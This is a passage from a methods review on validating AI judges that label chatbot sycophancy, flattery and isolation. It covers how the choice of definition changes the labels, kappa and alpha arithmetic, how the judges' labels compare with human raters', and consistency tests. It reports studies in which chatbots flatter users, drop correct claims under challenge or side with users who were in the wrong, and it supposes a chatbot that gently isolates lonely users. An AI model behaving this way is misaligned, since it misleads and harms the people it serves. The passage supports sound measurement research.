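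An unclear definition can also change the labels if judges interpret it differently. In one condition of *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026), a DeepSeek judge labeled 6.67% of replies sycophantic, while GPT-4o-mini labeled 35.30% of the same replies that way. The judges seemed to disagree about replies that neither endorsed nor refuted a false premise. Some of the gap was error, because GPT-4o-mini sometimes labeled an answer as both correct and endorsing the misconception.

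Conclusions sometimes hold when the measure changes. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) mainly measures whether a chatbot offers more considerations for the user's initial leaning than against it. Separate ratings of agreement and flattery also indicated sycophancy on average across its 30 tasks, which makes the finding much harder to dismiss as a product of one definition.

### A worked example with two models

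In this invented example, a judge labels 50 replies from Model A and 50 from Model B, all to users who have shared their writing. One definition counts all unsolicited praise as flattery. The other counts only unwarranted praise, whether or not the user asked for it. The judge applies both definitions perfectly, so any change in a reply's label comes from the definition and not from judge error.

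| Type of reply | Model A | Model B | Unsolicited-praise definition | Unwarranted-praise definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolicited praise, deserved | 20 | 5 | Flattery | Not flattery |
| Unsolicited praise, undeserved | 4 | 7 | Flattery | Flattery |
| Requested praise, undeserved | 1 | 5 | Not flattery | Flattery |
| All other replies | 25 | 33 | Not flattery | Not flattery |

Under the unsolicited-praise definition, the judge labels 24 of A's replies (48%) and 12 of B's (24%) as flattery, so A appears to flatter twice as often as B. Under the unwarranted-praise definition, it labels 5 of A's (10%) and 12 of B's (24%), so B appears to flatter more than twice as often as A. The overall rate falls from 36% to 17%.

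The disagreement rate is 31%, because the labels differ for every reply in the first and third rows. Changing the definition changed 10 of B's 50 labels, but B's rate stayed at 24% because five replies no longer counted and five others now did.

Suppose that a paraphrase of the unsolicited-praise definition changes 6 of the 100 labels. That is far below 31%, and six changed labels couldn't close the 12-reply gap between the models under that definition. The reversal therefore comes from the change in definition rather than the wording. Which model is worse depends on the claim being made. Someone worried that a chatbot misleads writers about their work would consider B's failing more serious, while someone who finds constant compliments tiresome might prefer B.

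### Whether judges follow the definition

Real judges also start with a prior notion of what a word like "flattery" means. Mamaev and colleagues suggest that if definition sensitivity is close to the paraphrase floor, the labels probably reflect that prior notion more than the definition in the prompt. Alternatively, the rival definitions may agree on the texts in the sample, so it helps to include cases where they clearly require different labels.

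*On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) found that judges partly follow definitions. When models were given definitions of toxic language borrowed from other datasets, narrow definitions, such as those limited to attacks on identity groups, made them label too few texts, and broad ones made them label too many. But when models had mislabeled texts after seeing only the category's name, adding definitions or examples corrected just 34.8% of the errors, and only 20.8% of those made with more than 90% confidence. Models were also about as confident when given the wrong definition, so their confidence can't be used to detect one.

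That study counts any departure from a dataset's human labels as an error, but those labels may not follow the written definition either. One borrowed definition of hate speech produced slightly higher accuracy than the datasets' own definitions. Most of the models were older, such as Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o-mini.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly by rewriting criteria for grading medical replies to require the opposite. A judge that followed the criteria should have reversed every verdict, but the judge tested reversed only 16.8% for one target model and 32.2% for another. A separate model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty despite a manual check. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, was also small and dated.

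Newer models that reason before answering follow the definition better, at least when the rule is explicit. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave judges two responses' exact results on five criteria and told them to name no winner if each response beat the other on at least one criterion. Six models without reasoning named a winner in 9% to 81% of these conflicts. Three models with reasoning turned on broke the rule twice in 9,720 judgments.

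Reasoning can't supply a rule that the definition leaves out, though. When Pan and colleagues didn't specify how to trade off the criteria, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol chose a winner without stating the assumption behind its choice in 29.8% of 400 conflicts. Similarly, if a definition of flattery doesn't mention partly deserved praise, the judge will probably choose its own rule for such cases without stating it.

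Labels can also change when the rules stay the same. He, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, reversed the order of the categories in a detailed codebook for political events, and four small models changed 21.2% of their labels. Accuracy hardly changed, so an accuracy check alone would not have revealed the problem. Researchers testing a judge that chooses among ten companionship labels should therefore shuffle the list as well as paraphrase it.

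Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, suggest replacing category names with codes such as L001 while keeping the definitions the same. If the labels change a lot when "flattery" becomes L001, the judge was relying on the name. The definition must also omit the original name, or the judge can still use it.

### Why clearer rules did not bring judges closer to people

If several judges disagree about a reply, the definition may be unclear. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested a procedure for rewording the definition until the judges agree, without any human labels. They used five judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on three existing sets of texts: news summaries, medical conversations and general dialogue.

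1. An editor model (Claude Opus 5.5) split each scoring guide into separate criteria. The medical guide already had them.
2. The judges applied every criterion to a development sample, and Han and Kim ranked the criteria by how often pairs of judges disagreed.
3. The editor rewrote the most disputed criteria, up to half of those in each guide and never more than five. It saw the texts that had divided the judges and their reasons. Where possible, the procedure added examples on which all five judges had agreed.
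4. The judges scored new texts with the edited guides.

Almost any edit that adds examples might raise agreement. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, found that examples and added context tend to bring human and automated scores closer together. Han and Kim therefore made a control version in which the editor rewrote the same number of other criteria, chosen at random.

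For the news summaries, the procedure raised agreement among the judges from 0.577 to 0.646 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The control version scored 0.572, so choosing the disputed criteria mattered. But agreement with human experts, measured by rank correlation, did not detectably change (0.501 before, 0.494 after). The control version agreed slightly more with the experts, at 0.516, though that difference could be chance. On the other two sets, neither kind of agreement rose enough to meet the standard Han and Kim set in advance. The medical set was a weak test because the edited criteria applied to only 15% of its texts.

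Han and Kim's explanation is that the editor could not know which reading of an unclear criterion the human annotators had used. Suppose flattery is defined as "excessive praise", and judges disagree about what is excessive. If an editor changed the definition to "praise in more than one sentence", the judges would agree more with each other, but no more with people who had taken "excessive" to mean "more than the work deserves". The editor and three of the five judges were also Claude models, which may have made it easier for those judges to share the editor's reading.

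People often rely on conventions that are not in the written definition. Tai and Li describe a codebook for deciding whether politicians are claiming credit for the outcomes of European summits. The original coders, after several rounds of training and discussion, reached an agreement (alpha) of 0.78. Independent coders who, like an AI judge, had only the written instructions reached about 0.43.

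Han and Kim recommend using disagreement between the judges to find unclear criteria, and a small set of human labels or the original instructions to decide what those criteria should mean. Tai and Li distinguish clarifying a rule that the definition already implies, which is a repair, from adding a rule that it doesn't imply, which changes what the label measures. Deciding that deserved praise no longer counts as flattery, for example, adds a new rule. A developer who does this between two model releases can't compare the old and new flattery rates unless the judge relabels the old replies using the new definition.

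### What to disclose

A reader needs the exact definition to interpret a labeled rate, because "we measured flattery" could describe both definitions in the worked example. The full prompt and the judge's version matter too. The prompt includes the order of the categories, any examples, and how many replies the judge saw at once. Mamaev and colleagues also recommend reporting how many texts were indeterminate and how the researchers turned those into a yes or no.

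Measuring the paraphrase floor, which is how often labels change when the definition is reworded but keeps its meaning, takes only a few rewordings and no human labels. If the judge varies between runs, studies should also report the repeat rate, which is how often labels change when the same prompt is run again. The rival definition should be one that an informed critic might prefer. Studies should report each model's results under each definition separately, because an average over both definitions would hide a reversal in how the models rank.

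For the worked example, an adequate summary would be: "The judge labeled 48% of Model A's replies and 24% of Model B's as flattery, defined as unsolicited praise. Rewording that definition changed 6% of labels. When we counted only unwarranted praise, the rates were 10% for Model A and 24% for Model B." The documentation would include both definitions and the prompts in full.

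## Agreement with human raters

A judge can be given a clear definition and still apply it badly. Researchers usually test for this by asking people to label some of the same replies and comparing the judge's labels with theirs. This comparison is the main evidence for the second premise of the argument from a label to a safety claim, that the judge applies the definition correctly. The evidence is hard to interpret, partly because the simplest statistic, the percentage of labels that match, is misleading for rare behaviors, and partly because people often disagree about the same reply.

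### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Raw agreement is the share of replies that two raters label the same way. Suppose a judge and a person each check 1,000 replies for flattery, with these results:

| | Person flags | Person does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 10 | 25 | 35 |
| Judge does not flag | 25 | 940 | 965 |
| Total | 35 | 965 | 1,000 |

The judge and the human rater agree on 950 of 1,000 replies, or 95%, but 940 of those are replies that neither flagged. The rater confirmed only 10 of the judge's 35 flags. A judge that never flagged anything would agree with the rater more often, on 965 replies.

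Cohen's kappa deals with this by subtracting the agreement that would arise by chance if each rater kept the same flagging rate but assigned the flags at random:

**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

Here each rater flags 3.5% of replies. By chance, both would flag 0.035 × 0.035 of them, or 0.1%, and neither would flag 0.965 × 0.965, or 93.1%. Chance agreement is therefore 93.2%, and kappa is (95 − 93.2) ÷ (100 − 93.2), or about 0.26. The judge that never flags anything has a kappa of 0.

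Now suppose flattery is common. Of 1,000 replies, the judge and the human rater both flag 475, each flags 25 that the other doesn't, and neither flags the remaining 475. Raw agreement is still 95%, but chance agreement is only 50%, so kappa is 0.90.

Part of the gap between 0.90 and 0.26 comes from the rarity of the behavior. A judge that matched the person on 95% of the replies the person flagged, and on 95% of the rest, would have a kappa of 0.90 if the person flagged half the replies and 0.55 if the person flagged 3.5%. The remaining drop, from 0.55 to 0.26, reflects a real weakness in the judge, which found only 10 of the person's 35 cases. Kappas for common and rare behaviors are therefore not directly comparable, and a low kappa for a rare behavior is a reason to look at the flagged replies.

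Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Unlike Cohen's kappa, it can handle more than two raters and missing labels. On a graded scale, it can also count small disagreements as less serious than large ones. For the first example, alpha is also 0.26.

*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025), the AnthroBench paper, shows the base-rate effect in real data. In the study, 37 professional raters on a crowdsourcing platform checked 924 exchanges for 13 human-like behaviors, with three raters per exchange. The raters agreed 95.6% of the time about whether a message referred to a friendship or romance with the user, but only 55.6% of the time about whether it showed empathy. Yet the alphas were almost the same,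 at 0.10 and 0.11.

If those percentages are averages over pairs of raters, they imply that raters saw a relationship reference in about 2.5% of cases and empathy in about half. For relationship references, the raters nearly always agreed that the behavior was absent but seldom agreed on the few possible cases. For empathy, their agreement was close to chance across the whole sample. The alphas alone don't show this difference, and the percentages alone would suggest that the raters could reliably identify relationship references.

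For ratings on a scale, researchers often report a correlation instead, as Anthropic did for Bloom's scores. A correlation shows whether two raters order the replies similarly. A constant offset doesn't affect it, so a judge that scored every reply two points too high could still correlate perfectly with people.

### What six studies found

Five other studies, including *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, have checked judges of social behavior against people. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots for manipulative design, including sycophancy. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) challenged 14 models' answers and labeled how each model responded, for example by apologizing or dropping its claim. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared models' verdicts on a stranger's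 conduct with their responses when the same account came from the user. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) applied ELEPHANT's definitions to chatbots in their consumer apps and through developer interfaces.

In the table, percentages are raw agreement and *r* is a correlation. Where three people labeled the replies, the kappa between humans is Fleiss' kappa, a version of the statistic for more than two raters.

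| Study | What raters labeled | Sample and raters | Human with human | Judge with human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 13 human-like behaviors | 924 exchanges; 37 crowd professionals, three per exchange | 56% to 96%; alpha 0.10 to 0.62 | Raw agreement similar or higher, with few exceptions |
| Kran and colleagues | Sycophancy | 1,680 examples; three annotators | Not reported | 89%, 95%, 95%; kappa 0.27, 0.57, 0.73 (three judges) |
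| Alnasser and colleagues | Whether the model kept its claim (four options) | 320 replies; one expert, plus a second on 100 of them | 69%; kappa 0.54 | 71%; kappa 0.52 |
| | Whether it validated or resisted the user | Same | 89%; kappa 0.69 | 87%; kappa 0.72 |
| *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* | Which considerations the chatbot raised | 160 conversations; four research assistants, two per conversation | 73% | 79% |
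| | Flattery, from 1 to 9 | Same | *r* = 0.22 | *r* = 0.45 |
| | Siding with the user, from 1 to 9 | Same | *r* = 0.42 | *r* = 0.30 |
| Li, Menon and colleagues | Whether the reply faulted the user's conduct | 70 replies; three experts | Kappa 0.72 | Kappa 0.78 with the majority |
| | Stance on the user's opinion (four options) | 70 replies; three experts | Kappa 0.82 | Kappa 0.76 with the majority |
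| Klem and Peters | Validation | 100 replies; two annotators | Kappa 0.56 | Kappa 0.26, 0.27 |
| | Indirect language | Same | Kappa 0.36 | Kappa 0.34, 0.22 |
| | Accepting framing | Same | Kappa 0.62 | Kappa 0.30, 0.19 |

Two AI judges can agree with human raters equally often and still report very different amounts of a behavior. In DarkBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each matched the human labels for sycophancy on 95% of examples. But judging by a figure that Kran and colleagues call "agreement on yes", Claude flagged only 43% of the examples that people considered sycophantic, while GPT-4o flagged 87%. On the full benchmark, GPT-4o labeled 13% of replies as sycophantic, about three times Claude's 4%.

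Pooling categories can also hide low agreement in one of them, so a claim about sycophancy should rest on the kappa for sycophancy. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the third judge, had an overall kappa of 0.70 across DarkBench's six categories, but only 0.27 for sycophancy. Its kappa of 0.90 for harmful content, which is much easier to recognize, raised the overall figure.

The verbal grades that researchers give these statistics don't help much. Alnasser and colleagues call an overall kappa of 0.67 substantial agreement, while Ibrahim and colleagues cite a scale on which an alpha below 0.67 is poor. Kappa and alpha are similar enough that a result of 0.65 could be "substantial" in one paper and "poor" in another.

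The most consistent agreement came from the study by Li, Menon and colleagues, probably because their raters had a narrow question. They decided only what stance a reply took, for instance whether it implied that the user had acted wrongly, and not whether it was sycophantic. The researchers then identified sycophancy by comparing the stance a model took toward a stranger with the one it took toward the user. The contestable step is therefore a comparison that readers can inspect, rather than part of the judge's prompt. Across seven models, between 28% and 46% of the critical verdicts on a stranger disappeared when the model addressed the user directly.

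### How a judge can agree with people more than they agree with each other

In several rows of the table, the judge agreed with human raters more than the raters agreed with each other. This is expected if individual raters make random mistakes and the judge makes fewer of them, even when people set the standard.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* works through the arithmetic. Its raters had a checklist of considerations for each decision, such as the risk of putting savings into shares, and marked which ones the chatbot had raised. Suppose every item has a right answer and each rater errs at random. Two raters with accuracies *a* and *b* will agree when both are right or both are wrong:

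**agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)**

If each research assistant is right 84% of the time, two of them will agree on 0.84 × 0.84 + 0.16 × 0.16 of the items, or about 73%. If the judge is right 93% of the time, it will agree with an assistant on 0.93 × 0.84 + 0.07 × 0.16, or about 79%. These are almost exactly the rates the study observed. In this calculation, an assistant agrees more often with the judge than with another assistant because the judge makes fewer errors.

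A similar calculation from test theory works for ratings on a scale. Dividing the judge's correlation with one person by the square root of the correlation between two people estimates the judge's correlation with the average of many such people. The estimate is about 0.96 for flattery (0.45 ÷ √0.22) and about 0.46 for siding with the user (0.30 ÷ √0.42).

So the judge seems to have rated flattery much as a large group of assistants would have, but its ratings of siding with the user seem to partly reflect something else. The sample is small, and the study found no clear difference between the judge-human and human-human correlations for siding with the user (p = 0.14). Still, the contrast between the two labels is a good reason to check each label separately, even when one judge produces all of them.

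Both calculations assume that raters' errors are independent, and neither can detect a bias that all the raters share. If the assistants and the judge all tended to count any warm phrase as flattery, the judge could match the group almost perfectly while measuring warmth rather than flattery. Under the agreement formula, the observed rates would also fit assistants who were right 16% of the time and a judge that was right 7% of the time. That is implausible for a simple checklist, but for a contested label such as isolation, it's less obvious that the majority of raters are right.

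### The case for a human-level standard

Ibrahim and colleagues expect a good judge to be "at least as consistent" with human ratings as those ratings are with one another, which is the usual standard. To make the comparison fair, they compared the judges with one randomly chosen rater out of three for each exchange, and compared the other two raters with each other.

One can reasonably argue that a judge is good enough if it agrees with human annotators as well as they agree with each other. Without an AI judge, a research team would hire annotators, often one per reply, and publish the results. If replacing an annotator with the judge changes the labels no more than replacing them with another annotator would, using the judge seems no worse than using people. Demanding more would hold the judge to a standard that the annotators could not meet. And where careful readers are evenly split,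 there may be no correct label.

Alnasser and colleagues apply this reasoning to their hardest distinction, whether a model maintained, softened, dropped or replaced its claim after a challenge. Kappa was 0.52 between the judge and the first expert, and 0.54 between the two experts. They conclude that much of the difficulty comes from the distinction itself and isn't specific to the judge.

The argument is sound about how much error a judge makes, but it doesn't address the kind of error. Suppose that people label replies for isolation correctly 84% of the time and err at random, so two of them agree on 73% of replies. Suppose also that a judge mislabels every reply in which a chatbot gently discourages contact, which is 16% of replies, and labels all the others correctly. Its agreement with a person is also 73% (0.84 × 0.84 + 0.16 × 0.16).

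A judge can agree with human raters as often as they agree with each other and still consistently miss gentle attempts to isolate users. Adding more human raters and taking the majority label would remove most of their errors, but rerunning the judge would remove none of its own. A chatbot that gently discouraged users from seeing other people would not be flagged, and a developer who switched from blunt to gentle discouragement would appear to have solved the problem. The less human raters agree with each other, the more systematic errors of this kind a judge can make while still meeting the human-level standard.

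### Replies on which people agree

Testing the judge on replies that human raters labeled the same way can reveal such errors. If the judge disagrees with the raters on one of these replies, the cause is probably not ambiguity in the reply. A label that raters agree on is also more likely to be correct than one person's label. If two raters are each right 84% of the time and err independently, they are right about 96% of the time when they agree on a yes-or-no label.

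Alnasser and colleagues ran this test, and the result weakens their conclusion about the hardest distinction. The two experts chose the same option, out of four, for 69 of the 100 replies they both labeled. The judge matched them on only about 31 of those 69 (44.9%). It should have done much better on these if the difficulty lay mainly in ambiguous replies. This was hard to see from the similar kappas of 0.52 and 0.54, partly because they came from different samples, one of 320 replies and one of 100.

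The judge did much better when Alnasser and colleagues merged the options into two, keeping the claim (perhaps softened) or giving it up. It then matched the experts' consensus 85.2% of the time. Its labels are therefore stronger evidence that models gave up their claim in about 17% of replies than that they softened it in 18%. The researchers advise more caution about the finer distinctions. The judge also labeled where the reply placed authority, how it treated the user and what support it offered, and it matched the consensus on these in 84% to 96% of cases.

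In the study by Klem and Peters, the judge did not meet even the ordinary human-level standard. On all three behaviors, the two annotators agreed with each other more than either agreed with the judge, although the margin for indirect language was small. The annotators agreed about framing on 83 of the 100 replies, and the judge matched them on only 64% of those. The judge labeled 53% of replies as accepting the user's framing, while the annotators labeled 31% and 36%.

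This is surprising because the judge, GPT-4o with ELEPHANT's scoring rubrics, had done well in Cheng and colleagues' own check. The new check used different annotators and replies from newer chatbots, all written to people whom a forum had judged to be in the wrong. It isn't clear from the figures which of these changes mattered, but a successful check on one set of replies may not hold for another, even with the same judge and definitions.

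Klem and Peters report that three of the four chatbots were more sycophantic overall in their consumer apps than through the developer interface. The judge's leniency or strictness could cancel out in this comparison, but only if it was the same for both kinds of access. The 100 validation replies, divided across four models, are too few to tell. The largest difference in the study doesn't depend on the judge, because the model had to give one-word verdicts. DeepSeek's model received the same quarrel from each side in turn, and it cleared both parties in 82% of cases through the developer interface and 43% in the app.

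Testing a judge only on consensus replies leaves out the hard cases. A judge could match people on every clear example of flattery and still label borderline praise in a way that no human would. A study should therefore report agreement on the full sample as well as on the consensus replies, as both of these studies did.

### Small samples, rare cases and shared instructions

Most of these human checks are small compared with the studies that depend on them. Alnasser and colleagues used a judge to label 32,340 replies, and a second person labeled 100. With 100 replies, a kappa of 0.54 has a margin of error of roughly ±0.13. With 70, as in each half of the check by Li, Menon and colleagues, a kappa of 0.78 has a margin of roughly ±0.15. A judge that reportedly "matches human agreement" could therefore be noticeably better or worse.

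The problem is worse for rare behaviors. If people would flag 3.5% of replies, a random sample of 100 would contain about three or four flagged replies, too few to estimate what share of them a judge would miss. Researchers can search for likely cases and add them to the sample, as Ibrahim and colleagues did, but the agreement figures then describe the enriched sample. Estimating agreement for ordinary conversations requires weighting the results back to the original mix.

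Relationship references stayed rare even with this enrichment. The judges' combined labels for them had a weighted precision of 1.00, but this average weights each label by how common it is, and nearly all the labels were "absent". A judge that never found a relationship reference would therefore have scored above 0.9.

Another limitation is that the people and the judge usually work from the same instructions, as they did in the studies by Kran and colleagues, Alnasser and colleagues, Li, Menon and colleagues and Klem and Peters. As in Cheng and colleagues' check, their agreement then doesn't show whether the definition is good. To find out, researchers could ask a second group of people a plain question with no rubric, such as whether the chatbot was telling the user what they wanted to hear. If the two groups disagreed, the definition would need attention even if the judge matched the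 first group perfectly.

Annotators who share instructions may also share conventions that the instructions don't state. Li, Menon and colleagues developed their labeling guide through repeated discussion among annotators, which is good practice and probably contributed to the high agreement. But newcomers with only the written guide might agree much less, as they did with the European summits codebook that Tai and Li describe. Researchers could measure this by having someone who didn't help write the guide use it to label the same responses.

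AnthroBench's raters had slightly different instructions from the judge. They were told that they were reading a conversation between two people, whereas the judge's prompt mentioned only "conversation partners". Not knowing that one speaker was a chatbot may have stopped raters from assuming that it couldn't have feelings or a childhood. But a rater who thinks the speaker is human has no reason to find "I also loved the park as a kid" odd, and may read a friendly remark as ordinary manners. Agreement with these raters is therefore better evidence of what the words express than of how a user who knows they are talking to a machine would take them.

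### Whose judgment is the standard

Agreement with humans can mean agreement with crowd workers, research assistants, specialists or the people who had the conversation. These groups may differ in what they want from a chatbot and what they notice in its replies.

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared labels from 11 models with human labels in 20 existing datasets, covering tasks from translation to conversation. On graded ratings, every model correlated better with non-experts than with experts. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that non-experts may rely on surface features that models also pick up, while experts apply stricter criteria. They also warn that people and AI judges can appear to agree because they share biases.

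The models in the study also agreed better with people about text written by humans than about text written by machines, which is the only kind companionship judges label. Agreement on safety labels was very poor. For example, GPT-4o's average kappa was 0.01 for medical safety. Part of the reason is that models often refused to give a label or gave an explanation instead, and the researchers replaced each invalid answer with a random one. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so current judges may do much better. The difference between experts and non-experts still matters, because crowd workers are the easiest people to recruit for a validation study.

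The choice of human raters to compare an AI judge with depends on the claim. Trained readers with a clear definition can judge whether a chatbot's replies contain a certain kind of statement. Users themselves are the right raters for a claim that they feel flattered or attached. A claim about psychological risk requires raters who treat the condition in question. For example, a crowd worker might consider it kind that a chatbot tells a lonely user it is there whenever they want to talk, but a clinician might worry about the same sentence if the user had a habit of seeking reassurance dozens of times a day.

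None of the six checks in the table used clinicians or asked users to label the replies they had received. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, 1,510 participants talked to the chatbot and rated how useful and enjoyable each conversation was, but research assistants who had only read the transcripts rated the flattery. The Social Sycophancy Scale also relies on people who read someone else's conversation. An outside reader may notice flattery that the user enjoyed without noticing, but may also overlook a remark that mattered to the user because of something in the user's past.

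Ibrahim and colleagues partly closed this gap with a separate experiment. They had 1,101 people talk for 10 to 20 minutes with a chatbot whose instructions either encouraged or prohibited the behaviors that AnthroBench measures. People rated how human the chatbot seemed on a five-point scale, with an average of 4.00 when the behaviors were encouraged and 3.25 when they were prohibited. This shows that the behaviors together affect the people in the conversation, but it doesn't validate the individual labels, because the two chatbots differed in all of the behaviors at once.

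Suitable experts are the obvious alternative to crowd workers, but the panel has to be large enough. By the standard formula for the reliability of averaged ratings, three of the sycophancy researchers whom Ye and colleagues surveyed would reach a reliability of only 0.40, and reaching 0.80 would take 18. Those researchers rated general descriptions of behavior, so fewer might be enough for specific replies with a clear rubric. But no study in the table had more than three people label the same reply.

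With so few raters, the majority label can reflect one person's opinion. In the study by Li, Menon and colleagues, the judge's kappa with the majority matched its kappa with the third annotator to four decimal places in both sets of replies, so that annotator was probably in the majority every time. The first and second annotators had a kappa of only 0.57 with each other on whether a reply faulted the user's conduct.

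A larger panel can also reveal disagreement that should not be averaged away. Suppose ten people label the reply to the grieving woman who asked whether she could have done anything to save her father, and six of them consider it sycophantic. A majority vote gives this reply the same label as one that all ten consider sycophantic. If the researchers keep the shares, 60% and 100%, they can check whether the judge is also less certain about the first reply. They can also report separate rates for groups whose views differ, such as clinicians and users, so readers can see whether a comparison between two chatbots holds for each group.

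This requires knowing how much of the disagreement reflects different views rather than mistakes. Some of the four dissenters may have misread the reply, while others may think that comfort matters more than accuracy three weeks after a death. Asking the same people to label the reply again a few weeks later would help to distinguish them, because raters who misread it will often change their answer and those who hold a different view will probably repeat theirs. Adding raters can reduce the effect of mistakes, but when raters hold different views, someone has to decide whose view the claim should rest on.

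## Tests beyond human agreement

Human labels are scarce, and people disagree most about the replies on which a judge most needs checking. Researchers can also test whether a judge applies a definition correctly in other ways. They can run the judge again on the same replies, compare it with other judges, give it conversations in which they planted the behavior, or change one detail and see whether the label changes. These tests detect different errors, so a judge can do very well on one and badly on another.

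### Repeat runs and harmless rewording

The easiest test is to have a judge score the same replies again. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) had several judges each score the same transcripts five times, rating from 1 to 10 how strongly the target model showed a behavior. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed a score. GPT-5's scores varied much more and tended to vary most on transcripts with high average scores, which are the ones that count toward a reported rate.

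A judge can give the same answer on every run and still be wrong. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested judges that choose the better of two replies. Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeat-run reliability in the study, at 0.992, but it also favored replies in one position. When the researchers showed every pair in both orders, its rate of choosing the first reply was 19 percentage points away from an even split. A judge that labels one reply at a time cannot have this bias, but it can have others that rerunning it would not reveal, such as treating every warm phrase as an attempt to keep the user talking.

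Researchers can also reword the replies and check whether the labels stay the same. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini answer 300 requests for advice or decisions in areas such as finance and hiring, and 56 requests involving violence, self-harm or crime. They translated everything into five languages and had GPT-4o-mini write ten variants of each advice reply. Six judges then answered yes or no on six criteria, including whether each reply was safe, whether it refused the request and whether it was culturally sensitive.

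The table gives some of the results, with the percentage of matching labels first and Krippendorff's alpha second.

| Comparison | Advice | Violence and similar harms |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal: one judge (Command-A) across six languages | 99.89%; 0.00 | 95.97%; 0.91 |
| Refusal: six judges, English | 99.77%; 0.40 | 95.47%; 0.90 |
| Safety: six judges, English | 73.77%; −0.04 | 91.95%; 0.60 |
| Cultural sensitivity: six judges, English | 85.36%; 0.19 | 53.75%; 0.03 |

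In the first row, Command-A's labels matched almost perfectly, yet its alpha was zero. Both figures would result if the judge had called just one of the 1,800 advice replies (300 in each of six languages) a refusal. That label would disagree with the labels on the other five versions of the same reply, lowering the overall match to 99.89%. Alpha would be zero because a judge that placed a single "refusal" at random would match equally often.

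The advice replies contained too few refusals to tell whether Command-A labels them erratically, the same problem as with AnthroBench's relationship references. The replies about violence contained many refusals, and there the alpha was 0.91. GPT-4o-mini gave every advice reply the same safety label in every language, so its labels were perfectly consistent but can't be used to tell which replies were safer.

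The judges agreed far more about overt harm than about whether advice was safe, where their agreement was no better than chance. This was partly because they seemed to define safety differently. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a chatbot should not give such advice at all, while the other judges were more permissive. Companionship labels are probably closer to the advice case, since a reply can encourage dependence without containing any sentence that is objectionable on its own.

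Vishnubhotla and colleagues also read some of Gemini 2.5 Flash's labels in English and Hindi. The judge was better at detecting what a reply contained than what it left out. In one case it labeled an English reply safe although the reply had no warnings, then labeled the Hindi translation unsafe for lacking them. This would matter for any label that depends on an omission, such as a chatbot's failure to suggest that a distressed user call someone.

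However, some of the study's ten variants changed more than the wording. One was a more enthusiastic endorsement, and another was more hedged. A flattery judge should treat "a decent essay" and "a superb essay" differently, so a changed label for these variants could be correct. Translation can also alter warmth, because French and Hindi speakers must choose between formal and familiar words for "you". Researchers need to confirm that a rewording preserved the behavior in question before they count a changed label as an error.

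### Agreement among judges

A second judge can reveal errors that rerunning the first one would miss. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scored emotional-support conversations on ten-point scales. The noise was 0.095 between runs of the same judge and 1.439 between different judges, about 15 times as much. The two were almost uncorrelated, so a judge's consistency on a conversation did little to predict whether other judges would agree with it.

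When judges agree, they may all be right or may share a mistake. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with human raters on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages, covering health, finance and everyday life. Three people rated each answer. The table shows the average correlation between pairs of raters.

| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
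|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality (checkable requirements) | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

On linguistic acceptability, two judges agreed about as well as two people did, with a correlation of about 0.36. If judges and people were all rating the same trait with some random error, a judge and a person should have correlated at about that level too. Their actual correlation was 0.21, or 58% of the correlation between two people. The equivalent figure was 66% for hallucinations and 88% for task quality, the only criterion with a checkable answer.

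Dividing the judge-person correlation by the geometric mean of the judge-judge and person-person correlations corrects for the noise of individual judges and people. The result is about 0.58 for linguistic acceptability, 0.67 for hallucinations and 0.83 for task quality. The judges and the people therefore each had a common view, but on the first two criteria these views only partly overlapped.

When labeling warmth, for example, several judges might all respond to exclamation marks and reassuring phrases, while people respond to whether the chatbot understood the problem. The judges would then agree with each other but miss much of what people meant by warmth. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that models learn to favor the same features because their training data overlaps and their later training is similar. The researchers can't tell whether the judges fail to notice what people notice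 or give it less weight.

Adding judges cancels out their individual quirks but not the ones they share. Mukherjee and colleagues extrapolate that even an unlimited panel of such judges would correlate less with two human raters than a third person does on the two more subjective criteria, linguistic acceptability and hallucinations. Converting the angles they report gives correlations of about 0.40 for the panel and 0.43 for the third person on linguistic acceptability, and 0.43 and 0.44 on hallucinations. A large panel would therefore be nearly as good as one more human rater, which may be enough for some purposes, but it would not replace a group of human raters. Two judges were enough to match a person on task quality.

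The usual way to express the loss from shared errors is as a number of effective votes, meaning how many independent judges would supply the same amount of information. For a panel of *n* judges:

**effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation between the judges' errors)**

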